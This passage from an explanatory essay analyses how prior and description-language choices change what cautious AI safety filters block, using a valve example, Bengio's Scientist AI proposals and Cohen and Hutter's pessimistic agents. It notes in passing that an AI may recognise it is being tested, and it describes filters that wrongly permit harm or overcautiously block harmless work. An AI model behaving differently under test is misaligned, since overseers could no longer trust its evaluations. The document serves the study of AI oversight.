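# How the choice of prior and description language changes what a cautious AI decision rule blocks

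## What a cautious filter does and why it needs a prior

A cautious filter is a safety check on the actions an AI agent proposes, such as running a program or changing a setting in a factory. The filter estimates how likely an action is to cause harm and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a fixed limit, the harm threshold C. The designers decide what counts as harm. The filter never picks actions itself, so its protection depends on how accurate its estimates are.

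Those estimates come from theories about how the world works. For an action that nobody has tried, several theories may fit everything observed so far and still predict different outcomes. A cautious filter refuses the action if any theory that remains plausible predicts serious harm. Which theories remain plausible depends partly on the data and partly on the weight each theory had before any data came in. Statisticians call that starting weight the prior.

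Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, made the proposal in February 2024 in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. He described what he called a perfectly safe way to act, in which an AI would keep track of every hypothesis that the data leave plausible and reject any action for which one of them predicts major harm. Later that year, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) developed the idea into theorems and tested it in a small simulation in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) published in 2025. LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is Bengio, is now developing a similar system called Scientist AI. Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million to LawZero. The system's core is a predictor that estimates how probable statements are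 and, by design, has no goals of its own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as a way to monitor other AI systems and block their harmful actions.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a toy example in which a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance. Before releasing that number, the system estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing it would lead to harm. That is far too high, so the system withholds the prediction.

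A cautious filter checks every action because testing an AI thoroughly once is not enough to justify trusting it from then on. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio calls such tests spot checks. A failed test reveals a problem, but a passed test is much weaker evidence of safety, because real use may differ from the test and an AI may recognise that it is being tested. Developers also cannot test every possible input in advance. The filter has the smaller task of assessing whether a particular action is safe in a particular situation, when that action comes up.

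### Theories, priors and Bayes' rule

A theory, here, is a complete probabilistic account of what an observer will see and of how likely harm is after each action. It can be as small as "this coin lands heads half the time" or as large as a program that simulates a chemical plant. The prior gives each theory a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The likelihood of a theory is the probability that it assigned to the data that actually came in. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the weight of the theory after the data:

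posterior = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all theories)

A seal is either sound, with a 10% chance of leaking on each use, or worn, with a 50% chance. An engineer suspects wear and assigns prior probabilities of 0.2 to "sound" and 0.8 to "worn". The seal then goes through three uses without a leak. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 for a sound seal and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 for a worn one. Multiplying these by the priors gives 0.146 and 0.100, and dividing each product by their sum gives posteriors of 0.59 for "sound" and 0.41 for "worn". After ten uses without a leak, the posterior for "sound" is 0.989. A colleague who started with equal priors would have reached 0.997, so the two engineers now nearly agree despite their different priors.

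The engineers agree because the theories assigned different probabilities to the same observations. If those probabilities had been equal, they would have cancelled out, and the engineers would still have their original weights.

Safety is one reason to keep several theories in this way, even when a single one would fit the data well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks (2025)*, a longer statement of the Scientist AI programme, points out that the usual ways of training neural networks reward only fit to the data. If two explanations fit equally well, a network can put all its belief in one of them without penalty. If the discarded explanation is the one that predicts harm, the warning is lost.

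### The valve

Suppose an agent that runs part of a plant proposes to open a valve further than anyone has before. Under theory S, this is safe, with a harm probability of 0.001. Under theory H, the pipe holds throughout the tested range but bursts beyond it, and the harm probability is 0.9. The harm threshold C is 0.05.

All past openings lie inside the tested range, and there S and H make identical predictions. Both therefore fit the data equally well. In the form of a ratio, Bayes' rule reads

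posterior of H ÷ posterior of S = (prior of H ÷ prior of S) × (likelihood of H ÷ likelihood of S)

and the last factor is exactly 1. Another thousand openings inside the tested range would multiply the ratio by 1 a thousand times. An opening beyond the range would tell the theories apart at once, but that is the very action on which the filter has to rule.

So the prior alone separates S from H. A filter could use the posterior average, which is the harm probability averaged over all theories by posterior weight. If H has weight w and S has the rest, the average is 0.9 × w + 0.001 × (1 − w), which reaches the threshold when w is about 0.055.

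| Prior weight of H | Posterior average of harm | Verdict at C = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.451 | block |
| 0.10 | 0.091 | block |
| 0.05 | 0.046 | permit |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | permit |

The example is simplified, since a real engineer would look up the pipe's wall thickness and ask what happened to similar pipes, but the underlying difficulty is common. Bengio's essay describes a version of it from the theory of causality, where even unlimited observational data can fit several causal models if the data do not cover every possible intervention. Those models agree about what people have seen but may disagree about what an untried action would do.

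### The committee

The case for going beyond the average rests on a thought experiment by Bengio and colleagues. Each member of a committee of wise people has a theory of the world, and all the theories fit the available data equally well. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. When an action is proposed, each member states how likely it is to cause harm.

Averaging the answers gives each committee member an equal vote. This works as long as the majority agrees with the member who is right. But if nineteen of twenty members believe S and one believes H, the average for the valve is (19 × 0.001 + 0.9) ÷ 20, or about 0.046, and the agent is allowed to open it. If the member who believes H is right, opening the valve bursts the pipe nine times out of ten.

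Suppose the committee instead uses the estimate of its most alarmed member. That estimate is 0.9, so the valve stays where it is. This procedure guarantees that the committee never underestimates the risk, because one member has the correct theory and the highest estimate cannot be lower than that member's. If the highest estimate is below the threshold, the true risk is too.

Using the average is reasonable as long as the weights deserve trust. If all twenty members are equally likely to be right, the chance of a burst on the available evidence is 4.6 per cent, and anyone who accepts risks of up to 5 per cent should be content to open the valve. But the weight on H came from the prior, and raising it from 0.05 to 0.06 lifts the average to 5.5 per cent, so the valve would stay closed. Few people could defend a prior to that precision. The highest estimate is 0.9 with either weight, provided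 that H remains in the set.

For any action, someone can write down a theory that matches all past observations and still predicts that the action will lead to disaster. One such theory might predict that the pipe will burst if the valve passes the mark, and another that it will burst if an operator whistles next Tuesday. A filter that took the maximum predicted harm over all such theories would block every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore weigh theories by their plausibility, as measured by the posterior. The theories that pass form the plausible set, and the filter takes only their harm predictions into account. There is more than one exact rule for deciding which theories belong to this set.

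A theory that predicted the data badly can be removed from the committee, as the worn-seal theory can after ten dry uses. But if nobody has ever whistled near the pipe, there is no evidence against the whistling theory, and only a low prior keeps it out. A low prior can also keep out the true theory. If the true theory's prior is zero, no amount of evidence will ever bring it in, because zero times any likelihood is zero. The committee's guarantee therefore assumes that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior above zero, a condition that statisticians call realizability.

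LawZero's current design depends more directly on the prior because it doesn't search for the most alarming theory. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a filter that compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it doesn't. The system withholds the answer when the increase reaches a set limit. Both figures come from a trained approximation to the posterior, which averages over theories, so the weight of a theory like H directly affects the decision. The paper acknowledges that a bad prior or too little data can make the posterior wrong. Its theorems address a different danger, that training might produce a predictor with hidden goals. They leave open whether the posterior assigns enough probability to the relevant hazards, so the filter could still allow the valve action even if the predictor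 matched the posterior perfectly.

### Two ways to go wrong

A badly chosen prior can cause two errors. If H is true and the prior gives it too little weight, the filter permits a harmful action. If S is true and the prior gives H too much weight, the filter blocks a harmless one.

In his essay, Bengio makes a similar distinction for neural networks that only approximate the posterior. Such a network may miss a plausible hypothesis, which he regards as the serious danger because the AI can then be confidently wrong about harm. Or it may include a spurious one, which worries him much less because the correct hypothesis is still in the set and the result is some unnecessary caution. More computation can in principle fix a bad approximation, but it can't fix a bad prior, which produces the same two faults even in a machine that computes the posterior exactly.

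Unnecessary caution does little harm only where doing nothing is safe. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the conservative option, and they say that cases where abstention carries its own risk need a separate analysis. If the plant has to open the valve wider to relieve a dangerous pressure, a filter that forbids it may cause an accident. An agent that is allowed to do almost nothing is also of little use. The 2024 paper lists overcaution first among its open problems, noting that some simple theories may classify harmless actions as harmful however large the dataset grows.

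Both errors occurred in the simulation that Bengio and colleagues ran for that paper. An agent repeatedly chose among ten arms, like the levers of a slot machine. Ten yes-or-no features described each arm, and a hidden string of ten yes-or-no values determined which features were rewarded. Each of the 1,024 possible strings corresponded to a different theory of the rewards. If a single reward exceeded a certain limit, the machine exploded and the game ended. The researchers intended this to model a conflict between profit and safety. Each game lasted at most 25 moves, and the researchers averaged the results over 10,000 games.

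A filter that took the worst case over a large plausible set rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom blew up but earned little. With a very small set, the filter rejected almost nothing and the agent often blew up. A filter that used the posterior average allowed no deaths when C was low and many when it was higher. Even a filter that knew the true theory let the agent die often at C = 0.1, because C limits the risk of each action and these risks accumulate. Twenty-five actions with a risk of 0.1 each give a 93 per cent chance of an explosion. At the valve's threshold of 0.05, the chance would still be 72 per cent.

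The prior in this experiment was correct, because the researchers drew the hidden string at random with equal chances and the filter started with equal weights on all the strings. The errors therefore came from the size of the plausible set and the level of the threshold, and the results cannot show how much worse a wrong prior would have made them. The pipe in the valve example did not come from a known distribution, so someone has to choose the weights of S and H. Bengio's essay suggests basing them on how briefly each theory can be written down "in some language", but it doesn't name the language.

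## Four rules for deciding which theories count

After the data are observed, each theory has a posterior weight and predicts a probability that the proposed action will cause harm. A cautious filter needs a rule that turns these weights and predictions into a single number to compare with the threshold C. Three rules come from the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues, and a fourth comes from an earlier design for a pessimistic agent. Given the same theories and weights, the rules can disagree about whether to block the action.

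Write p(τ) for the posterior of a theory τ, and h(τ) for the probability of harm that τ assigns to the proposed action.

### Averaging and maximising

In this notation, the posterior average is

posterior average = sum of p(τ) × h(τ) over all theories

The filter blocks the action if this average exceeds C. Each theory can add at most its own posterior to the average, so with C at 0.05, a theory with a posterior of 0.04 would not trigger a block by itself even if it predicted certain disaster.

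The maximising rule picks the theory with the largest product p(τ) × h(τ). The filter then compares that theory's unweighted harm probability, h(τ), with C. The posterior therefore affects which theory is picked, but doesn't lower the harm probability that is compared with C.

Bengio and colleagues prove that this works in the long run under strict conditions. The observations must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, no two theories may describe the same distribution, and the true theory must have a prior above zero. A theorem that J. L. Doob published in 1949 then implies that the posterior concentrates on the truth. From some point on, the true theory τ* has the highest posterior of all. Let τ′ be the theory that the maximising rule selects. Then

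p(τ*) × h(τ′) ≥ p(τ′) × h(τ′) ≥ p(τ*) × h(τ*)

The first step holds because no theory has a higher posterior than the true theory, and the second because τ′ has the largest product. Dividing both ends by p(τ*) gives h(τ′) ≥ h(τ*), so the filter doesn't underestimate the risk.

The proof doesn't show how much data this takes. Its conditions also rarely hold for an agent, because the agent's actions change what it observes next. They fail for the valve too. S and H make the same predictions everywhere inside the tested range, so the posterior never concentrates on one of them.

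### Two ways to draw up the plausible set

The α rule starts by ranking the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest. A theory τ enters the plausible set if

p(τ) ≥ α × (the total posterior of τ and every theory ranked above it)

The filter then uses the highest harm probability in the set. If α is 1, the set contains only the top theory, and a smaller α admits more. The set is always finite, even when there are infinitely many theories. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduced this cut-off for an agent that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to the demonstrator taking it, and it asks the demonstrator the rest of the time.

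The β rule uses the same ranking and adds theories from the top until together they hold more than a fraction β of the posterior. Cohen and Hutter (2020) built it in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* for a reinforcement learner, an agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible. The agent works out the expected reward of each course of action under every theory in the set, then picks the course whose lowest expected reward is highest. A filter has no rewards to maximise, so the version here keeps the set and replaces the lowest reward with the highest harm probability.

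### Verdicts on the valve

Suppose theory S, under which opening the valve is safe, starts with 64 times the weight of theory H, under which the pipe bursts. Both theories fit the data equally well, so the posterior of H is 1/65, or about 0.015. The harm probabilities are still 0.001 under S and 0.9 under H, and C is 0.05.

| Rule | Harm estimate | Verdict | Posterior of H at which the rule starts to block |
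|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.0148 | permit | about 0.055 |
| Maximising rule | 0.9 | block | about 0.001 |
| α rule, α = 0.05 | 0.001 | permit | 0.05 |
| α rule, α = 0.01 | 0.9 | block | 0.01 |
| β rule, β = 0.95 | 0.001 | permit | 0.05 |
| β rule, β = 0.99 | 0.9 | block | 0.01 |

The maximising rule selects H because 0.9 × 1/65 is about 0.0138, while the product for S is 0.00098. Under the α rule, H ranks last, so the accumulated total is 1 and H is included only if its posterior is at least α. Under the β rule, S alone covers 98.5 per cent of the posterior, so a β of 0.95 includes only S, while a β of 0.99 also includes H.

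LawZero's newer filter uses the increase in the odds of harm. If leaving the valve alone has a harm probability of 0.001, opening it multiplies the odds by about 15. Whether the filter blocks this would then depend on the limit for such an increase, which Bengio and colleagues leave to the designers.

The β rule gives the same verdicts as the α rule when there are only two theories and β equals 1 − α, but their verdicts can differ when there are more theories. Suppose H exists in four versions, each with a slightly different bursting point just beyond the tested range. The versions share the posterior of 1/65 equally, so each has about 0.004, and each still predicts a burst with probability 0.9 for the proposed opening. The posterior average is still 0.0148. At α = 0.01, the α rule now permits the action because no version of H reaches the cut-off. The β rule at 0.99 still blocks it because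 it needs two versions of H to reach the required coverage. The maximising rule also blocks it, although with fifteen versions it would select S and permit the action.

This example changes only how the hazard is listed, as several narrow theories instead of one broad one, and not the pipe itself. This kind of change doesn't affect the average, but it affects each of the other three rules to some degree. The β rule is affected least because it counts the combined weight of many small theories, but this also lets in more far-fetched ones. At β = 1 − α, its set always contains every theory in the α rule's set and may contain many more.

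### Why the α rule keeps the true theory

The α rule has a guarantee that does not require independent data. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest harm estimate in the plausible set is at least as high as the true one at every step and for every action the agent might propose.

The proof tracks the inverse of the true theory's posterior, 1 ÷ p(τ*), which grows when the truth loses weight. Take the seal that is either sound or worn, with priors of 0.2 and 0.8, and suppose it is in fact sound. The inverse starts at 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. A use without a leak, which has a probability of 0.9, brings it down to 3.22. A leak, which has a probability of 0.1, raises it to 21. Its expected value after one use is therefore

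0.9 × 3.22 + 0.1 × 21 = 5

which is exactly where it started. The data can mislead the engineer on a particular day, but on average they do not push the true theory down, at least by this measure.

The same thing happens in general. After an observation, Bayes' rule multiplies the inverse by the observation's probability under the weighted mixture of all theories, divided by its probability under the truth. To find the expected value, we weight each possible observation by its true probability, which cancels the denominator. This leaves only the mixture's probabilities, which add up to at most 1. The expected value of the inverse therefore never rises, which makes the inverse a supermartingale.

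Ville's inequality implies that if such a quantity is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share whose price is not expected to rise. If the price had more than a one-in-ten chance of ever growing tenfold, an investor could buy the share, sell it if that happened, and make a profit on average, which contradicts the assumption.

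The rest takes three steps:

1. Set k to 1/δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the inverse never reaches 1/δ times its starting value, so the posterior of the truth never falls below δ times its prior.
2. If α is less than δ times that prior, the posterior of the truth always stays above α. The accumulated total in the α rule can't exceed 1, so the true theory always passes the cut-off.
3. As with the committee, the highest estimate in a set that contains the truth can't be lower than the true probability.

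Bengio and colleagues also derive a weaker bound from step 1 that needs no plausible set. The true harm probability is at most the largest product p(τ) × h(τ), divided by δ times the prior of the truth. If H is true with a prior of 1/65 and δ is 0.1, this bound is 9, which gives no information because no probability exceeds 1. The α rule avoids this problem but needs more computation, because approximating its plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

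A cleverer proof could not improve much on step 1. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two theories that disagree only about the first observation. That observation has probability δ under the true theory and 1 under its rival. If it occurs, the true theory's weight drops to about δ times its prior and never recovers, because all later data fit both theories equally well. With a prior of 0.01 and δ at 0.1, the true theory's weight would stay at about 0.001. Less contrived cases may not allow much improvement either. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a survey of methods built on Ville's work of 1939, describes his inequality as "quite tight" in practice.

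### A condition that nobody can check

Using the guarantee requires choosing an α below δ times the prior of the true theory, but nobody knows that prior because nobody knows which theory is true. If δ is 0.1, α must be below 0.05 when the true theory has a prior of one half, and below one in ten million when its prior is one in a million.

In the valve example, an α that looks reasonable can easily be too large. If H is true and has a prior of 1/65, the condition with δ = 0.1 requires an α below 0.0015. An α of 0.01 blocks the action in the table, which is the right verdict if H is true, but the theorem does not guarantee that verdict. In the form that Cohen and colleagues use, the probability that the truth always stays in the set is at least 1 − α/p, where p is the truth's prior. This lower bound is only 35 per cent at α = 0.01. At α = 0.05 it is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

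Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the truth. They say designers will have to estimate this prior, but that they can offer no general guidance on how to do so. They count this difficulty among the main weaknesses of their results.

Making α extremely small does not solve the problem, because it admits nearly every theory that the data have not refuted, including the theory that the pipe bursts if an operator whistles. The imitating agent then asks for help more often. The proven upper limit on the number of these requests scales with α⁻³, so it grows a thousandfold whenever α shrinks by a factor of ten. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a better limit is possible.

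The agent can need far less help than this suggests. Cohen and colleagues tested their agent on a simulated travel adviser who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The agent considered about half a million models of the adviser, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 490 times per run on average, and no client quit. But almost any two models in this example disagree about recommendations that the agent will eventually see, so experience steadily weakens the wrong ones, whereas experience inside the tested range doesn't help the agent tell S from H.

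Another construction, from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020), avoids the unknown prior by comparing each theory's posterior with that theory's own prior. A theory stays in the set as long as its posterior is more than δ times its prior. By the same inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the truth never leaves the set, whatever its prior, as long as that was above zero. In one example, about an urn of 1,000 red and green balls, a prior that put almost no weight on the true mix of colours widened the set of possible mixes, but the guarantee still held. *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) applies the idea to estimating unknown functions, where a poor prior also enlarges the set without invalidating it.

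This solution would make a cautious filter block too much. Removing a theory from such a set requires evidence against it, and there is none against H or the whistling theory. Even with a prior of one in a trillion, H would stay in the set and block the valve forever. The filter would also block every other untested action, because each has its own disaster theory. The α rule can dismiss such theories without evidence because it uses the prior, which is also why it can dismiss the true theory.

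### What happened when the cut-off changed

Bengio and colleagues compared three of the rules in the simulation with the exploding slot machine, but did not test the β rule. An arm's expected reward was the number of its features that the hidden string rewarded, and each payout varied randomly around that number. They set the explosion limit at roughly the expected reward of the best arm in an average game, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous.

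An α close to 1 produced the small plausible sets that so often let the agent blow up, and an α close to 0 produced the large ones that blocked almost everything. The agent earned more with the small sets, but at C = 0.1 this advantage began to disappear for the highest values of α, because early deaths left too little time to collect rewards. The large sets kept deaths and rewards low even when C was permissive. For values of α in between, the α rule performed much like the posterior average, sometimes doing worse on both deaths and reward and sometimes better on both. The maximising rule was about as cautious as the α rule with a low α, although the game violated the conditions of the maximising rule's theorem.

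Every theory started with the same prior, 1/1,024, and the researchers never varied it. For a δ of 0.1, the guarantee therefore requires an α below 0.1 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.0001. With an α this small, the filter's plausible set contains all 1,024 theories before the first move. The filter evaluates each arm using the theory that rewards every feature the arm has, which is also the theory with the highest risk of explosion, so it forbids almost everything.

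A larger α causes a different problem at the start of the game. When all theories have equal weight, an α of 0.01 admits exactly 100 of them. The rule breaks ties arbitrarily, so the true theory has only about a one-in-ten chance of being included. If it is left out, it can enter the set only after data have raised its relative weight, and the agent is already playing by then.

The researchers also measured how often the highest estimate in the set was at least as high as the true risk, using an agent that chose arms at random, with no filter and no explosions. At larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms whose true harm probability was 0.5, a filter with a large α usually underestimated the risk. The good overall score came from the less dangerous arms, so a filter can look reliable on average and still fail on the actions where it is most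 needed.

### Precedents and mentors

The β rule has a condition similar to the α rule's. The theories outside its set together hold less than 1 − β of the posterior, so any theory with a posterior above 1 − β must be in the set. The true theory therefore stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ if 1 − β is less than δ times the true theory's prior.

Cohen and Hutter use this to prove a result about unprecedented events, meaning anything that has not happened so far. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event, even if its designers never thought of the event or could not define it. The probability is at least

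1 − (1 − β) ÷ (c × the prior of the true theory)

where c is a positive constant that depends on the event.

The proof relies on an altered version of the true theory, in which all rewards drop to zero forever once the event occurs. Until then, the two theories make the same predictions, so the altered theory's posterior remains a fixed fraction c of the true theory's. If β is close enough to 1, the altered theory stays in the plausible set. Causing the event is then worth nothing in the worst case, so the agent does something else. The altered theory must be on the agent's list of theories, so Cohen and Hutter assume that recognising the event takes no more computing power than theories on the list may use.

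The required β can be very close to 1. If the true theory has a prior of 0.01, the altered theory has a tenth of that, and the designers accept a 5 per cent chance of failure, β has to be 0.99995. The constant c is the ratio of two priors, so it also depends on how the prior treats the extra clause about the event. The proof applies to all unprecedented events, whether harmful or welcome. Opening a valve further than ever before is unprecedented even if the pipe would hold, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will leave that action to others.

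Cohen and Hutter therefore give their agent a mentor to explore for it, either a human or an existing policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent samples one theory of the world and one theory of the mentor from its posteriors, then calculates the reward the mentor would collect if both were true. If that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's worst-case value is zero for every course of action.

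In the long run, the agent collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, however high β is. These results hold in the limit, and Cohen and Hutter don't estimate how long the agent takes to approach it.

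A mentor can provide the evidence that a filter prevents the agent from collecting. If an experienced operator opens the valve beyond the tested range once and the pipe holds, the posterior of H drops from 0.015 to about 0.0016. The α rule at 0.01 and the β rule at 0.99 would then permit the action, while the maximising rule would permit it only after a second success. Bengio and colleagues suggest that adding a mentor to their filter could plausibly limit overcaution, but they leave this as an open problem. The mentor also takes on the risk. If H is true, the operator's first attempt has a 90% chance of bursting the pipe, and the theorem on unprecedented events explicitly excludes the mentor's actions.

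A period of supervised operation could also ease the condition on the prior. Cohen and Hutter point out that designers can let the mentor choose the first actions and then treat the resulting posterior as the new prior. The true theory may by then have a large weight, so that a moderate β is enough. Cohen and colleagues suggest the same for α, but add that it fails when most theories behave almost identically during the supervised period. A single step can nearly double the true theory's weight if half the theories confidently predict the wrong thing, but each step adds very little if every wrong theory errs only once, at a different time. If the mentor keeps the valve inside the tested range, the observations never distinguish S from H, and the ratio of their weights stays as the designers first set it.

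## How a description language sets the prior

To set the starting ratio of S to H, the designers could follow Bengio's suggestion and make each theory's prior proportional to 2 to the power −L, where L is the theory's length in bits. This formula uses only length, not anyone's opinion about pipes, but a theory's length depends on the language chosen to write it in, and that choice can change the ratio a great deal.

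### From length to weight

Here, a description language is a code that assigns strings of 0s and 1s to theories. The description length of a theory is the number of bits in its shortest string. No complete description may be the beginning of another, so that a reader always knows where one ends. A language with only four theories could use the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111. The simplicity prior then gives the theories weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. The weights in any such code add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), and dividing each weight by the total gives a proper prior.

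A description's weight is also the probability of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit and stopping when the tosses spell out a complete description. For a particular description of L bits, that probability is 2 to the power −L, so each extra bit halves it. A theory whose description is ten bits longer than another's therefore gets about a thousandth of the other's weight.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend this prior as a way to follow both Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory that agrees with the observations, and William of Occam, who advised preferring the simplest. Equal weights would satisfy Epicurus, but they are impossible for an infinite list of theories because each share would be zero. The simplicity prior favours short theories and still gives every theory in the language a weight above zero, which the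 guarantees for cautious filters require.

"Simple" here only means "short in this code". Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, notes that description lengths and probability distributions correspond to each other, so a theory is simple relative to a code just as an event is probable relative to a distribution. The correspondence also runs from distributions to codes, so the engineer who gave the "worn" seal a prior of 0.8 and the "sound" one 0.2 could call this a simplicity prior by choosing a language in which "worn" takes two bits fewer than "sound". A preference for simplicity doesn't limit the ratio of two theories' priors until someone chooses a language.

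In his essay, Bengio expects existing human theories to have short descriptions in the language he has in mind, because an AI can refer to them by their place in the encyclopedia of human knowledge, for example by citing a paper. It would have to spell out a new theory in full. An undocumented way for pipes to fail would therefore take many more bits to describe than a well-documented one. This may be a sensible bias, but it gives a low starting weight to any hazard that nobody has written about yet.

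### The shortest program

Programming languages are the most general description languages. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a string of one thousand 9s with a random number of a thousand digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s, whereas a program for the random number has to contain practically all its digits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, which takes its name from the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is

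K(x) = the length of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x

U, the machine that runs the program, must be universal, meaning that it can run every program. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) defines a universal machine as one that, for every machine T, has a fixed string of bits, called a prefix, that makes it behave like T on whatever input follows. The prefix works like the software that lets one kind of computer run programs written for another. There are infinitely many universal machines, and Rathmanner and Hutter point out that choosing one amounts to choosing a scheme for encoding all the others. The choice of machine is therefore also a choice of description language.

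A theory can be a program that computes the probability of each possible observation. The program's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is then the L in the simplicity prior. Ray Solomonoff, who proposed the first prior of this kind in 1964, applied it directly to sequences of observations. The weight of a sequence is the sum of 2 to the power −L over all the programs that output it, where L is now the length of each program, leaving out programs with unnecessary bits at the end. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes that this assumes a sequence deserves more weight if a short program outputs it, and also if many programs do. No algorithm can compute K for every string, so real systems have to use approximations, such as the length of the shortest program they find within a time limit.

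Background knowledge can shorten a description too. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine also receives y as input. If y explains how metal fails under pressure, a program for H can refer to y instead of including the explanation. Giving a language a basic word for bursting has much the same effect as supplying y in advance.

### At most a constant

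The invariance theorem is the main mathematical reason for not worrying about the language. For any two universal machines U and V, the complexity of any x on U differs from its complexity on V by at most c bits, where c is a constant that depends on the two machines but not on x.

The proof uses an interpreter for V that runs on U and has length I. Any program for V also runs on U if the interpreter is placed before it, so the complexity of x on U is at most its complexity on V plus I. Swapping the machines gives the opposite bound, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) applies the theorem to hypotheses and adds that evidence will eventually override the difference in their priors, but openings inside the tested range cannot override it for S and H.

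A difference of c bits changes a weight by a factor of 2 to the power c. Even a very short interpreter of 100 bytes has 800 bits, and 2 to the power 800 has 241 digits. The ratio between two theories' weights can change even more, because a new language may lengthen one theory and shorten the other, each by up to c bits. These are upper limits. If the new language lengthens every theory by the same number of bits, the ratios don't change.

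The order in which the machines and the sequence are chosen also matters. Sterkenburg explains that if the two machines are chosen first, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks to zero as the sequence grows. But if someone picks the two machines after seeing the sequence, the difference in complexity can be "literally anything". This second case applies to designers who already have S and H in front of them when they choose a language.

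Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that every string has a complexity of 1 on some universal machine. They regard this as a philosophical nuisance, since such a machine would have to be absurdly biased towards that string. They propose using only natural machines, for instance those with a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. But there is no agreed reference machine, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) only partly solves the problem of finding natural ones. Their proposal rules out absurd languages, but it is less useful for the valve, where a few bits can change the verdict and two reasonable languages may differ by that much.

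The theorem is more reassuring for a system that only predicts than for one that acts. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence of 0s and 1s, the complexity of the sequence limits the number of errors, and changing the machine changes that limit by at most a constant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses the same kind of prior to choose actions and can have no invariance theorem, because a bad choice of machine can have drastic consequences. A cautious filter resembles AIXI in this respect, because wrongly permitting a single action may burst the pipe, and wrongly refusing one prevents the observation that would have corrected the mistake.

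### Grue emeralds and strings of zeros

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the underlying problem in 1955, before anyone had defined Kolmogorov complexity. He invented the word "grue" and called a thing grue if someone examines it before a future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. All the emeralds examined so far are green, so they are also all grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second theory predicts that the first emerald examined after t will be blue.

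Whether "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a time depends on the language, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains. Goodman also defined "bleen", which swaps the two colours, so a bleen thing is blue if someone examines it before t and green otherwise. People whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen", so their definition of "green" would mention a time. The two vocabularies are symmetric, so no rule about the form of definitions can favour one of them.

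Neth applies the same idea to the simplicity prior. Suppose a string begins with ten zeros. In Python, a two-line program prints zeros forever, while a program that prints ten zeros and then only ones needs a counter and takes six lines. A prior based on Python therefore makes another zero more likely than a one. But program length depends on which operations are basic in the language. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" universal machine, the program for ten zeros followed by ones is shorter, and a prior based on that machine may make a one more likely. The definition of the simplicity prior gives no reason to prefer Python.

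Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have used it, or words for the same things, in many more past predictions. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, objects that the symmetry between the two words holds only in contrived cases. Usually other facts distinguish green from grue, and a good account of induction can use them. Someone could restore the symmetry by translating all of science into grue-like terms, but the two versions might then just describe the same facts in different words.

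Norton's objection is useful in the valve example because engineers can draw on pressure ratings, metallurgy and the records of other plants, which S and H don't contain. But this knowledge has to enter the filter as data or as part of the theories, because a prior based only on bit counts doesn't include it.

Like the grue theory, H fits everything observed up to some point and predicts something different beyond it. Hardly anyone believes emeralds are grue, but pipes do burst at high pressure and water does freeze below a certain temperature. A language that needs a long description for every such change would give the right answer about emeralds but could give the wrong one about the valve.

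### The valve in three languages

Suppose the designers are choosing between three languages. The lengths below are made up for illustration, and the calculations are original to this example, not taken from Bengio and colleagues or Cohen and Hutter.

Language A is a general-purpose language in which S takes 10 bits and H takes 16, because the description of H must spell out bursting in more elementary terms. The 6-bit gap gives S 64 times the weight of H, which produces the posterior of 1/65 used earlier.

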